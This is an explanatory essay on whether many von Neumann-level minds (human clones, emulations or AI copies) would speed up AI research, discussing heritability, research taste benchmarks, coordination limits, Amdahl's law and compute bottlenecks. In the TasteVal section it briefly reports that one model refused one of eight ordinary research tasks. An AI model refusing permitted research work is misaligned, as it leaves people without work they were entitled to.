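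The result counts against the strongest version of Aschenbrenner's guess that ten Alec Radfords could very quickly solve very many of OpenAI's problems. Meta had star researchers and a great many chips, but its rivals stayed ahead even after losing some of those researchers to it. A defender of the guess can fairly reply that even very highly paid stars are ordinary compared with von Neumann, and that 50 people who join a large company do not get to redesign everything it does.

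### Regression to the mean

The human clones in Dai's proposal would on average be less able than von Neumann, because of regression to the mean. His ability came from his genes and from everything else that shaped him, including his tutors and chance events in the development of his brain. Anyone chosen for being so extreme was probably lucky in both respects, and a clone would inherit only the genetic luck.

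The size of the effect depends partly on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait, within a population, that comes from genetic differences. Twin studies mostly put the heritability of adult intelligence between 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose general scientific ability follows a bell curve and von Neumann was one in a billion, or six standard deviations above average. If heritability is h, and the clones grow up in ordinary, unrelated circumstances, their average is 6h standard deviations above the population's, and the standard deviation among them is √(1−h²).

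| Heritability | Average clone, in standard deviations above the mean | How rare that is | Clones in 1,000 who match the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.65 | 3.9 | 1 in 21,000 | about 3 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 1 in 1.3 million | about 23 |

At a heritability of 0.5, even 10,000 clones would include only about three people at von Neumann's level, and about 11 million people alive today would be more able than the average clone. At 0.8, only about 6,000 living people would be more able than the average clone, and few of them work on AI, so a thousand such clones would be a substantial addition to the field.

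These numbers are only a guide, because nobody knows whether ability follows a bell curve so far from the average, and achievement in science also depends on motivation and interests. Dai intended to educate the clones from birth, and an excellent education could raise their average. The project could also give the most responsibility to the clones who turned out best.

Brain emulations and a revived von Neumann avoid the problem because both start from the adult, whose abilities already reflect his tutors and luck. Copies of an AI system that had reached von Neumann's level would be as able as the original.

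### Research taste

When chips are scarce, exceptional researchers help more by using computing power efficiently than by working faster. This requires research taste, the ability to choose the right experiments and interpret their results well. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) therefore describes taste as a multiplier on compute efficiency. Taste matters most in the people who decide how a whole laboratory uses its chips, because their good decisions improve the work of everyone who carries them out.

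Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this skill directly in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and defending models against hostile prompts. The researcher being tested, human or AI, decides which experiments to run but writes no code. The same AI programmer, Claude Opus 4.8, runs every experiment and reports the results without interpreting them. Each attempt can use one H100, a chip common in AI research, for up to 40 hours of computing within a total of 120 hours.

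The score is a ratio of computing time. If the human baseline took 40 hours to reach a given result and a model reached it in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many of whom had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became its baseline.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied from task to task. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and its multiplier on the other seven was 2.25. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, including the chip, and the experts' cost $9,123.

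| Researcher | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.03 |
| o1 (2024) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 0.12 |
| Best human attempt on each task | 1.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 1.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 2.30 |

OpenAI's o1, one of the low scorers in this table, needed its whole 40 hours to get as far as the best experts would have got in about three. It often tried one idea and then spent the rest of its time adjusting the settings. Differences in judgement alone can therefore change the computing power needed for a result by a factor of ten or more. Jaffe and Sherburn do not report how much the best experts beat the typical ones, so their work does not show how much human researchers differ in ability.

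In the previous section's laboratory, a 26-fold rise in labour made progress 1.9 times as fast at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If the von Neumanns also got 2.3 times as much out of each hour of computing, progress would be roughly 4.2 times as fast.

That would probably be too optimistic for work at the scale of a real AI company. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are quick to score and need only one chip. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, so that models had to build their own tests, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, this drop could be due to chance. The people who set the human baseline also still had the advantage of knowing how the scoring worked.

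On these problems, better taste also helped Opus 5.5 reach a good answer much sooner but improved its final answer only a little. At the end of the 40 hours, its improvement over a deliberately weak starting solution was 1.14 times the best expert's.

Thinking longer between experiments seems to help. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. When Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep thinking while experiments ran, it began to predict results and to decide beforehand what would make it abandon an idea. Its efficiency rose by a further 38%, although the uncertainty is large enough that the true gain could be zero. Someone as quick as von Neumann would probably have this kind of advantage, since he could do more thinking before the next result came in.

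The human experts were still better in some respects. The best of them began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of Anthropic's models, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. TasteVal gives every researcher a fixed problem, so it doesn't test how well they choose problems, which is where a person of von Neumann's ability might add the most.

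### Breadth of knowledge

Von Neumann's knowledge was also unusually broad and deep. In October 1947 the mathematician George Dantzig went to see him about linear programming, a new method for finding the best plan under constraints. Dantzig had searched for existing work on his problem and found nothing. By his account, von Neumann grasped the problem within minutes and then lectured him on it for more than an hour. Von Neumann had recently finished a book on game theory with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and he suspected that the two subjects were mathematically equivalent. The theory of duality, which pairs every linear programming problem with a mirror-image problem, grew out of that guess.

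Fewer people can do this now, because there is more to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who devised the research equation) argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to study for longer or specialise more narrowly before it can add anything. He found both trends among American inventors, and their teams grew steadily larger. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he estimated that Nobel laureates and great inventors began productive work about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its start.

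Human clones of von Neumann would have to master a much larger body of work than he did, and this burden of knowledge reduces their value. It also makes any mind that can learn everything more valuable, and AI systems already come close to doing so in mathematics. In Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, the mathematician Ken Ono says he doubts he could ask a question that AI couldn't place in an area of mathematics.

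How much such minds would speed up AI research depends on how many advances could be made by combining existing ideas. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks there are many. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he gives the example of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which eight researchers, mostly at Google, published in 2017. He reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented it two years earlier. Several groups were already using its central component, attention, which lets a model draw directly on any part of a text.

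Two years looks like the most anyone could have saved, given when the other components appeared. Researchers had published attention by 2014, but the shortcut connections that make very deep networks trainable appeared in their standard form only in December 2015. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, came in July 2016. Someone working in mid-2015 would have had to invent close substitutes for both shortcut connections and layer normalisation. Related methods existed by then, so a very able researcher might have managed it. By late 2016 every major component was available, and a person who knew them all would have saved well under a year.

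Hindsight also makes the right combination look more obvious than it was. *You Could've Invented Transformers*, on gwern.net, proposes a tutorial that would rebuild the design step by step from much simpler language models. Such a tutorial could show that every step makes sense, but not how many other sensible steps a researcher in 2015 would have tried first, or how much computing power those attempts would have used.

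The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that skill with known problems and known ideas is the most important part of research. His *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026) argues that AI has begun to automate proof but has shown very little sign that it can ask powerful questions or open new fields. The number of possible mathematical statements grows exponentially with their length, so a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still run out of time long before reaching most of the interesting ones, unless it had a way to find them.

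Ord makes the point more precise by counting information. A theorem contains only one more bit than the yes-or-no question it answers, which is the answer. Whoever poses the question has already chosen it from a vast number of others, which can be half the work or more.

His most telling examples are ideas that came surprisingly late. Someone could have explained the key ideas behind fractals and the geometry of curved surfaces and higher dimensions to Euclid in an afternoon, with drawings in the sand, yet mathematicians took another two thousand years to think of them. Knowing more facts would not have helped Euclid. If progress towards superintelligence depends on ideas of this kind, a thousand people who are fast and well read could miss them for a long time.

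Patel accepts that AI has these limits but thinks they matter less in AI research. AI systems have solved famous problems in mathematics without the abilities Ord describes. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value a new theory above a long list of answers. AI companies mainly want to know which recipe trains a better model. Patel points out that fifteen years of progress in deep learning needed little new theory. Persistent work on well-defined problems, with ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields, could therefore bring these companies a lot of progress.

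TasteVal gives some support to this view. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a major component missing from the existing literature, and most of the successful ones combined published methods. The human experts' submissions followed the same pattern: 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned a known recipe, 8% altered an existing method, and none introduced a wholly new one. Combining known ideas was enough to match or beat the experts on a fixed problem with 40 hours of computing, but the tasks gave both models and humans little opportunity for deeper work.

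The distinction between combining ideas and opening a field is also not sharp. One of Ord's examples of a new field is Descartes's union of geometry with algebra, both of which were ancient subjects by then. Similarly, von Neumann is often called the founder of game theory, but the French mathematician Émile Borel had already described games of strategy mathematically. Borel doubted that the theory's central theorem held in general, and von Neumann proved it in 1928.

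Someone still has to supply the ideas that others combine. Attention was new in 2014, and a survey of earlier work on language models would not have found it in finished form. Ord expects theorem-proving within an established field to run into diminishing returns after a few decades, until somebody opens a new field. If AI research is similar, a thousand von Neumanns could make rapid progress at first by finding combinations that people have overlooked, then slow down as those ran out, unless some of them were also good at finding new questions.

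## More researchers and faster researchers

A company that cannot find better researchers can still get more thinking done by adding minds or running the same minds faster. A thousand people working for a year put in as many hours as one person working for a thousand years, but the results would differ. The thousand have to divide the work, keep up with one another's findings and avoid duplicating them. The lone researcher has none of those problems and can follow a line of thought through hundreds of steps that each depend on the last, but has to do everything in turn.

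### Why extra researchers achieve less and less

A manufacturer that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do the same thing twice. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out that doubling the inputs to research might not double its output. Two teams might discover the same algorithm, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

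Avoiding duplication takes coordination, which becomes harder as a group grows. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a thousand people form 499,500. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Adding agents at first made each one more efficient, but in larger groups coordination took more work and each added agent helped less.

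Some steps also have to wait for others. Trammell imagines a team trying to speed up production at a robot factory. However many engineers join the team today, they will not double productivity within ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

The exponent λ in the research equation combines all these losses, and researchers can measure them using teams of AI agents. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave up to 1,024 copies of one OpenAI model six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch, without internet access. On pandoc, which converts documents from one format to another, a single agent's version passed 34% of the tests. The version built by 128 agents passed 51%, and the one built by 1,024 passed 55%, so the last eightfold increase in agents added only four percentage points.

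Larger groups also worked faster. The group of 8 agents had passed the 30% mark by the 90-minute check, the group of 32 by the 60-minute check, and the group of 128 by the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents therefore worked about three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. This estimate is rough because it comes from one program and the checks were half an hour apart.

How much a team gains depends heavily on the task. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, find that teams of AI models follow the same laws as networks of computers, and that the structure of the task limits what a team can gain. In Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The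 agents could work separately as long as they had many unrelated faults to fix. But when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, every agent ran into the same bug, edited the same code and undid the others' work, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. Carlini solved the problem by compiling most of the kernel with an existing compiler and only a random selection of files with the new one, so that different agents met different bugs.

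AI research can also be hard to divide among workers. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared a single agent with four that worked in parallel without communicating. The parallel agents did better on three of the four tasks, by 21% in one case, but did no better on the task closest to AI research, improving the training of a small language model.

Communication often helps. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, tested agents on puzzles that require them to work out unfamiliar rules. Agents that shared their findings solved as many puzzles as a group about four times as large whose members worked alone. But the paper also found that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress. Both conditions are common in AI research, and the thought experiment assumes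 that computing power is limited.

Digital researchers also use chips that could run experiments, so a team has to be worth the chips it uses. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested two leading models on building software, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and their scores were significantly better in only one of the four settings. When *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gave teams and single agents the same total budget, teams of agents working independently did 35% worse than a single agent on a web research test.

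### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell thinks the usual growth models underestimate the problem. A λ below 1 makes each extra researcher less useful but sets no limit, so with enough researchers, technology could still advance as far as you like in ten minutes. He therefore adds a quantity that he calls parallelisation technology, which covers everything that helps researchers divide their work, coordinate it and put the results back together. Carlini's trick with the second compiler is an example, and so is a simulator that lets the robot factory's engineers test many changes at once. Research then advances according to whichever is scarcer:

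effective research input = min(raw research input, parallelisation technology)

Suppose a laboratory has 4,000 researchers and tools that allow 10,000 to work usefully at the same time. It can add 1,000 von Neumanns and stay well below that limit. If it instead adds a million AI researchers, about 99% of its workforce will have nothing useful to do until the tools improve.

In the past, Trammell thinks, these tools have usually improved quickly enough that a shortage of researchers held technology back more. Automation could reverse this, because the number of AI researchers could grow far faster than any human profession. He distinguishes three cases:

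- **The tools improve at least as fast as research input grows.** The ceiling never matters, and an intelligence explosion happens if the usual models predict one.
- **The tools improve more slowly than research input grows, but faster than the technology under study.** Progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly.
- **The tools improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth.** Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

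The research equation shows why the last two cases differ. If λ and β are both 1, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the usable research input divided by efficiency. When each doubling of efficiency comes with tools that double the usable input, the ratio and the growth rate stay the same. When the tools more than double the input, the growth rate rises.

Nobody knows which case describes AI research, and Trammell says the question has "barely been studied". He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to find the size beyond which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in the way. Fixing the period matters because research also slows as a problem gets harder, and a longer experiment would mix up the two effects. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much they increase that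 size.

The problem he suggests is NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as efficiently as possible. The history of their records could also help show whether many people could have found the improvements at the same time. That would be possible if most improvements work independently of one another, but unlikely if each works only on top of earlier ones.

AI systems already work on this problem. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 attempts by 18 models. The best model, Claude Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap to the human record. But the report compares models, not population sizes. Zhan and colleagues did vary the population size, but their agents were copying the behaviour of existing programs and could test whether they had succeeded. Researchers looking for a better learning algorithm don't know what the answer looks like, so they could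 easily reach the ceiling sooner.

Trammell thinks automation will greatly speed up innovation despite the ceiling, and that the open question is whether the acceleration will continue. Genewein and colleagues similarly call it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect.

### Dividing work among identical minds

Copies of one researcher may also make slower progress than researchers who think differently. Trammell remarks that one Einstein working with one Bohr might have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred Einsteins. Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr argued for decades about what the theory meant, and Bohr had to sharpen his account to answer Einstein's objections. A second Einstein would have been more likely than Bohr to agree with the first.

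Shared blind spots can make a group much less likely to find a crucial idea. Suppose each researcher has a 5% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one of 100 researchers notices it is over 99% if they think independently, but still 5% if they all think exactly alike.

Real copies would fall between these extremes, and researchers disagree about how alike today's AI systems think. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 23 language models in 13 languages and found that their answers to open-ended questions varied less than human answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) criticises an earlier study of the same effect, which had no human answers for comparison. That study's best-known finding was that 25 models produced only two main kinds of metaphor about time. A repeat of the test found more than two kinds on each of 12 topics. Metaphors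 are in any case weak evidence of whether copies would choose the same experiments.

Human clones would probably vary more than digital copies, because the non-genetic luck that lowers their average ability also makes them differ from one another. At a heritability of 0.8, clones would have only the non-genetic fifth of the general population's variance in ability, so their standard deviation would be about 45% (√0.2) of the population's. Dai's plan to educate them together from birth would help them cooperate but also remove some of this variety.

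Copies have advantages that partly make up for thinking alike. New ones arrive already trained and briefed, so Trammell expects a large, one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. Coordination can also add little overhead. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), the agent that directs the others accounts for at most 0.5% of the text the system generates, compared with 8% to 11% in an earlier system. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents used a shared database to reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had known the theorem was true since the 1990s, so the agents didn't have to decide which direction was promising.

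Identical minds can also divide up their work without being told how. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, every agent received the same instructions apart from an identification number. In groups of 128, agents began to choose reviewers based on what each had worked on, and in the group of 1,024, several specialized in merging other agents' code. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model to work in teams of up to nine, with a single reward for the whole team. On software projects, the share of agents hired to lead others rose from about 1% to 11% during training. The trained teams scored about the same on average as a single copy that generated as much text, but took a third of the time. Using teams did not help on coding tests.

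Specialisation can change what a group finds more than how efficiently it finds it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that searched open-source software for security flaws, sharing a forum and deciding for themselves where to look. They found 266 flaws. Agents working separately found 21, but they generated only about a quarter as much text and were told to search only the central parts of each program. In those parts, both methods needed about the same amount of text per flaw. But only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the coordinated group mostly found flaws that the separate agents had missed.

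But a group whose members know different things may still reason alike. A hundred Einsteins who had each studied a different science would bring different facts to quantum mechanics, but might all still dislike the idea that chance is fundamental to it. Trammell calls the present lack of diversity in AI systems a severe limitation, but thinks engineers can eventually fix it because they can alter artificial networks much more freely than brains. For example, a company could train some copies to prefer unfashionable ideas, and AI teams might then become more diverse than human ones.

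### Running minds faster

A faster mind doesn't duplicate its own work or hold meetings with itself, but it still has to wait for experiments. Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a program that computers cannot split up limits the benefit of adding processors. In a textbook example from Taylor & Francis, a program that is 99% divisible runs only about 50 times faster on 100 machines. The same formula applies to a project in which only some of the work speeds up:

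S = 1/((1−p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project's time spent on work that a faster mind can speed up, s is how many times faster that work becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 days of thought and coding and 40 days of waiting for experiments. A mind 50 times faster does the thought and coding in 1.2 days, but the experiments still take 40, so the project takes 41.2 days, which is about 2.4 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast mind would need 40 days, so the speed-up of the whole project can't exceed 2.5 times.

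Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to science as a whole and concludes that even infinitely powerful AI could speed up research by at most a factor of 1/(1−p). He acknowledges that this is a simplification, because it assumes the bottlenecks stay as they are.

Fast thinkers have a strong incentive to spend less time waiting for experiments. They could think harder about which experiments are necessary, use smaller ones, stop failures sooner, rewrite slow code, or run experiments side by side instead of in sequence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers could cut the waiting from 40 days to 10 by tripling the thought and coding from 60 days' worth to 180. This would slow down researchers who work at ordinary speed, but it could save time for much faster ones.

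| Speed of thought | Days with the original plan | Days with the redesigned plan | Speed-up with the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 190 | 1.0 |
| 5 times human | 52 | 46 | 2.2 |
| 50 times human | 41.2 | 13.6 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 times human | 40.1 | 10.2 | 9.8 |

The redesign would be a mistake at human speed because it would almost double the length of the project. For researchers who think 50 times faster, it triples the benefit of their speed. Nobody has had a reason to spend months of thought to save a few weeks of computing, so the waiting that human researchers accept today is a poor guide to how much waiting is unavoidable.

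Researchers would still have to wait for some results, because training changes a model's internal numbers in many small steps, each starting from the result of the one before. Trammell notes that more chips allow more experiments at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each one finish sooner. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that many problems, including physical simulations, also can't be solved efficiently in parallel because their steps depend on one another.

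### The Slow corporations argument

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate what speed, numbers and talent would achieve together. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the main author, finds it hard to imagine a company with vastly more labour than today's, so he begins with one that has much less.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
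|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median at a leading AI company | similar to a leading AI company's after rapid hiring | level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

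An H100-year is the work that one H100 chip does in a year. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience one calendar year as 50. To them, the company's 10 million chips seem to run at a fiftieth of their normal speed, so the table lists only 200,000 H100-years for each year they experience.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. SlowCorp has the same computing power, but its staff have only a week to decide how to use it. The step up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many people, and they are more capable and have 50 times as long to think. He concludes that AutomatedCorp should progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times.

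To challenge anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would gain little, he imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans. To them, a company with human researchers would be AutomatedCorp. They could argue that the extra speed would hardly help, but they would be wrong if SlowCorp would be crippled. People who make the same argument about humans need a reason to believe that the benefits of speed run out at roughly the human level.

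All three companies have the same total computing power, so AutomatedCorp could progress 20 times as fast only if it learned about 20 times as much from each hour of computing. In TasteVal, the best AI system was only 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, though it did not have 50 years to think.

### Where the symmetry might fail

Greenblatt and Lifland concede that the two steps might not be equal. Losses from duplication and coordination probably increase as a company grows, so they gave SlowCorp only 5 times fewer staff than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times more. This implies a λ of 0.7 for the smaller step and 0.3 for the larger, which makes each step worth a factor of about three. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason, credited to Trammell, for λ to fall in this way. A growing workforce would divide up the most easily divisible tasks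 first, leaving later recruits with tasks that are harder to divide.

Another difference is that a week is an unnatural length of time for human work, because people lose much of it getting started and switching between tasks. SlowCorp also loses all its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp mainly raises its other researchers to the level of its best. If a few brilliant people make most of the important decisions, losing them would hurt SlowCorp more than improving everyone else would help AutomatedCorp.

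A company might also have roughly the right balance of staff and chips already. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the crop but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. He doubts that AI research is so finely balanced. In the twelve years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that began the boom in deep learning, the computing power used for research grew more than ten-million-fold, and the additional power kept being useful.

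Commenters on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* disputed that evidence. One argued that the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, meaning those close in scale to the largest current training runs, rather than computing power in general. Companies bought more chips but also built larger systems, so the number of such experiments they could run did not rise in the same way. AutomatedCorp could run no more of them than NormalCorp. The commenter doubted that researchers could have invented tool use or reasoning models by experimenting only on GPT-2-sized systems, because these were too weak for the ideas to show any benefit.

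Greenblatt replied that experiments well below the frontier should still teach researchers something about larger systems. Developers still use the transformer, for example, which researchers first tested on far smaller systems. The frontier keeps moving, so if lessons never carried over to a larger scale, past algorithmic progress would be irrelevant to future AI. Another commenter answered that many ideas fail when companies scale them up, and guessed that developers usually test a new method within a factor of 100 of the final scale.

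Greenblatt also suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final system. If it designed that system to use about a thousandth of the training compute otherwise available, it could run many experiments at close to that scale. He estimates that this would set the company back by a little over four years' worth of algorithmic progress, which it would make up in under three months at 20 times the normal pace. The commenter who had raised the objection agreed that this strategy was plausible. But it works only if the smaller system is large enough to benefit from the ideas that matter, and the two disagreed about whether it would be.

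Another objection weakens the basis for the estimate of a tenfold speed-up. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for each researcher, and a commenter pointed out that nobody today would know what to do with them. Many large training runs take longer than the one week SlowCorp has, so it couldn't finish them. In a world that had always had few researchers and abundant chips, people would have developed highly parallel training and automated their experiments much more thoroughly. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but it is very hard to guess how much slower. Part of its imagined failure therefore comes from the sudden change, and that part isn't evidence of how much AutomatedCorp would gain.

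Some readers thought AutomatedCorp would waste much of its labour. One suggested that 1,000 research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and preferred an estimate of 10 rather than 20. The reply was that speed matters more than numbers in this scenario. With a λ of 0.4, about the harshest penalty Greenblatt had heard of, having 50 times as many workers is worth only about as much as making the original workers 5 times faster. AutomatedCorp's researchers are already 50 times faster. Another reader doubted the value of the speed. He suspected that thinking longer about an experiment soon stops improving it, and that researchers acquire taste mainly by seeing results.

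### What human clones would gain

Very little of the Slow corporations argument applies to human clones. A thousand of them would raise NormalCorp's staff from 4,000 to 5,000 but still leave it only one year to work. If the clones were only as good as their colleagues, they would speed up research by about 9% with a λ of 0.4, or 18% with the λ of 0.75 that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses. Even 10,000 such clones would speed it up only by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6. These figures all ignore any shortage of chips. Nearly all the difference a thousand clones made would therefore have to come from their being better than the existing staff.

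Better researchers are also somewhat faster. In Halmos's story, von Neumann was about five times as fast as his audience, and clones who did all their thinking and coding at that pace would finish the 100-day project in 52 days. They would have much less scope than digital minds to redesign the project. During a six-week training run, clones would have six weeks to work out what to try next, while emulations running at 50 times human speed would have the equivalent of almost six years.

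## Whether computing power limits what talent can do

A six-week training run comes late in a process that starts with much smaller ones. Suppose a researcher thinks of a new way for a language model to represent word order. She first trains two tiny models, one with the change and one without, and compares how well they predict text. If the change helps, she repeats the comparison at several larger sizes to see whether the benefit lasts. The few ideas that still help go into a near-frontier test, close in scale to the company's largest run. The company adopts a change for its next model only after this test, because a mistake at that stage could waste months of computing on tens of thousands of chips.

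These trials use most of the computing that companies do for research and development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% into experiments, broadly defined as any training that did not directly shape a released model.

Chips are seldom the problem in the early stages. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) said that small experiments are limited mainly by coding time, so people who coded faster could run many more of them. Chips are more often the problem in the later stages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has 100,000 chips for experiments, and that its largest training run would occupy all of them for 100 days. The table shows how many experiments of each size would fit into those 100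 days if the laboratory ran nothing else.

| Stage | Size compared with the largest run | Experiments in 100 days | Share for each of 1,000 von Neumanns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 1/100,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Larger trial | 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Near-frontier test | 1/10 | 10 | 1/100 |

A von Neumann in this laboratory could try a new idea every day at the smallest size but would share each near-frontier test with 99 colleagues. He could argue well about which ten ideas to test, or combine several in one run, but then he would have to wait.

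Digital researchers would also compete with their own experiments for chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

### The Manhattan Project

Sceptics can point to the Manhattan Project, which spent far more on producing uranium and plutonium than on the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. That laboratory, Los Alamos, was probably the greatest gathering of scientific talent of its time, and von Neumann became a consultant there in 1943. Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998) puts spending on the project up to the end of 1945 at about $1.9 billion. Los Alamos received $74 million of this, or 4%, while Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the enriched uranium and plutonium, received nearly $1.6 billion, or 84%.

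The plants also determined how soon the bomb could be ready. The Hiroshima bomb contained nearly all the highly enriched uranium that Oak Ridge had produced by then, and a thousand more theorists at Los Alamos would not have sped up its production. Chips, like fissile material, come from enormous specialised factories that take years to build.

Von Neumann's own contribution, however, shows how talent can make a scarce material go further. In 1944 the physicists found that plutonium from reactors would start its chain reaction too early in a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of material into another. Hanford's plutonium would have been useless without a different design. The solution was implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with precisely shaped explosives that von Neumann helped to design. Implosion also needed much less material for each bomb. After the first test, in July 1945,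 the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, suggested taking the uranium bomb apart and making several implosion bombs from the same uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because of the delay this would cause.

The comparison with chips fails in other ways. A chip can be reused after each experiment, whereas a bomb uses up its material. Physics also sets a minimum amount of material for a given bomb design, but nobody knows the minimum computing power for a superintelligence, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for any given capability. The thousand von Neumanns would also start with a large stock of installed chips, whereas the physicists at Los Alamos had to wait for their uranium.

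### Two estimates from the same companies

Sceptics have used estimates of σ from other industries to quantify the bottleneck. Forethought quotes researchers at Epoch AI who cite 0.7 for American manufacturing. With equal weights on labour and compute, a σ of 0.7 would limit the speed-up from unlimited talent to about fivefold. But the manufacturing estimate may not apply to AI research, because an AI laboratory can often learn what it needs to know from models a thousand times smaller, and a factory can't shrink its washing machines in the same way.

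Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from AI companies themselves. They collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that companies keep costs down by using more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper. The strength of this response reveals σ:

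ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. Each company has its own constant to allow for lasting differences between companies.

This version gave a σ of 2.58, which would make labour a very good substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, because larger AI systems may need larger experiments. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

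E = x · K/T

T is the compute used for training, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If they can learn what they need from a run a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. The second version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more near-frontier experiments.

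The same behaviour can produce both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose wages stay the same while computing becomes 10 times cheaper and the largest training runs grow 1,000-fold. A company that used to spend equally on staff and research compute now spends three times as much on compute as on staff.

- **Counting raw compute**, the company uses 30 times as much per employee after a tenfold fall in price. That is a strong response, and σ comes out at about 1.5.
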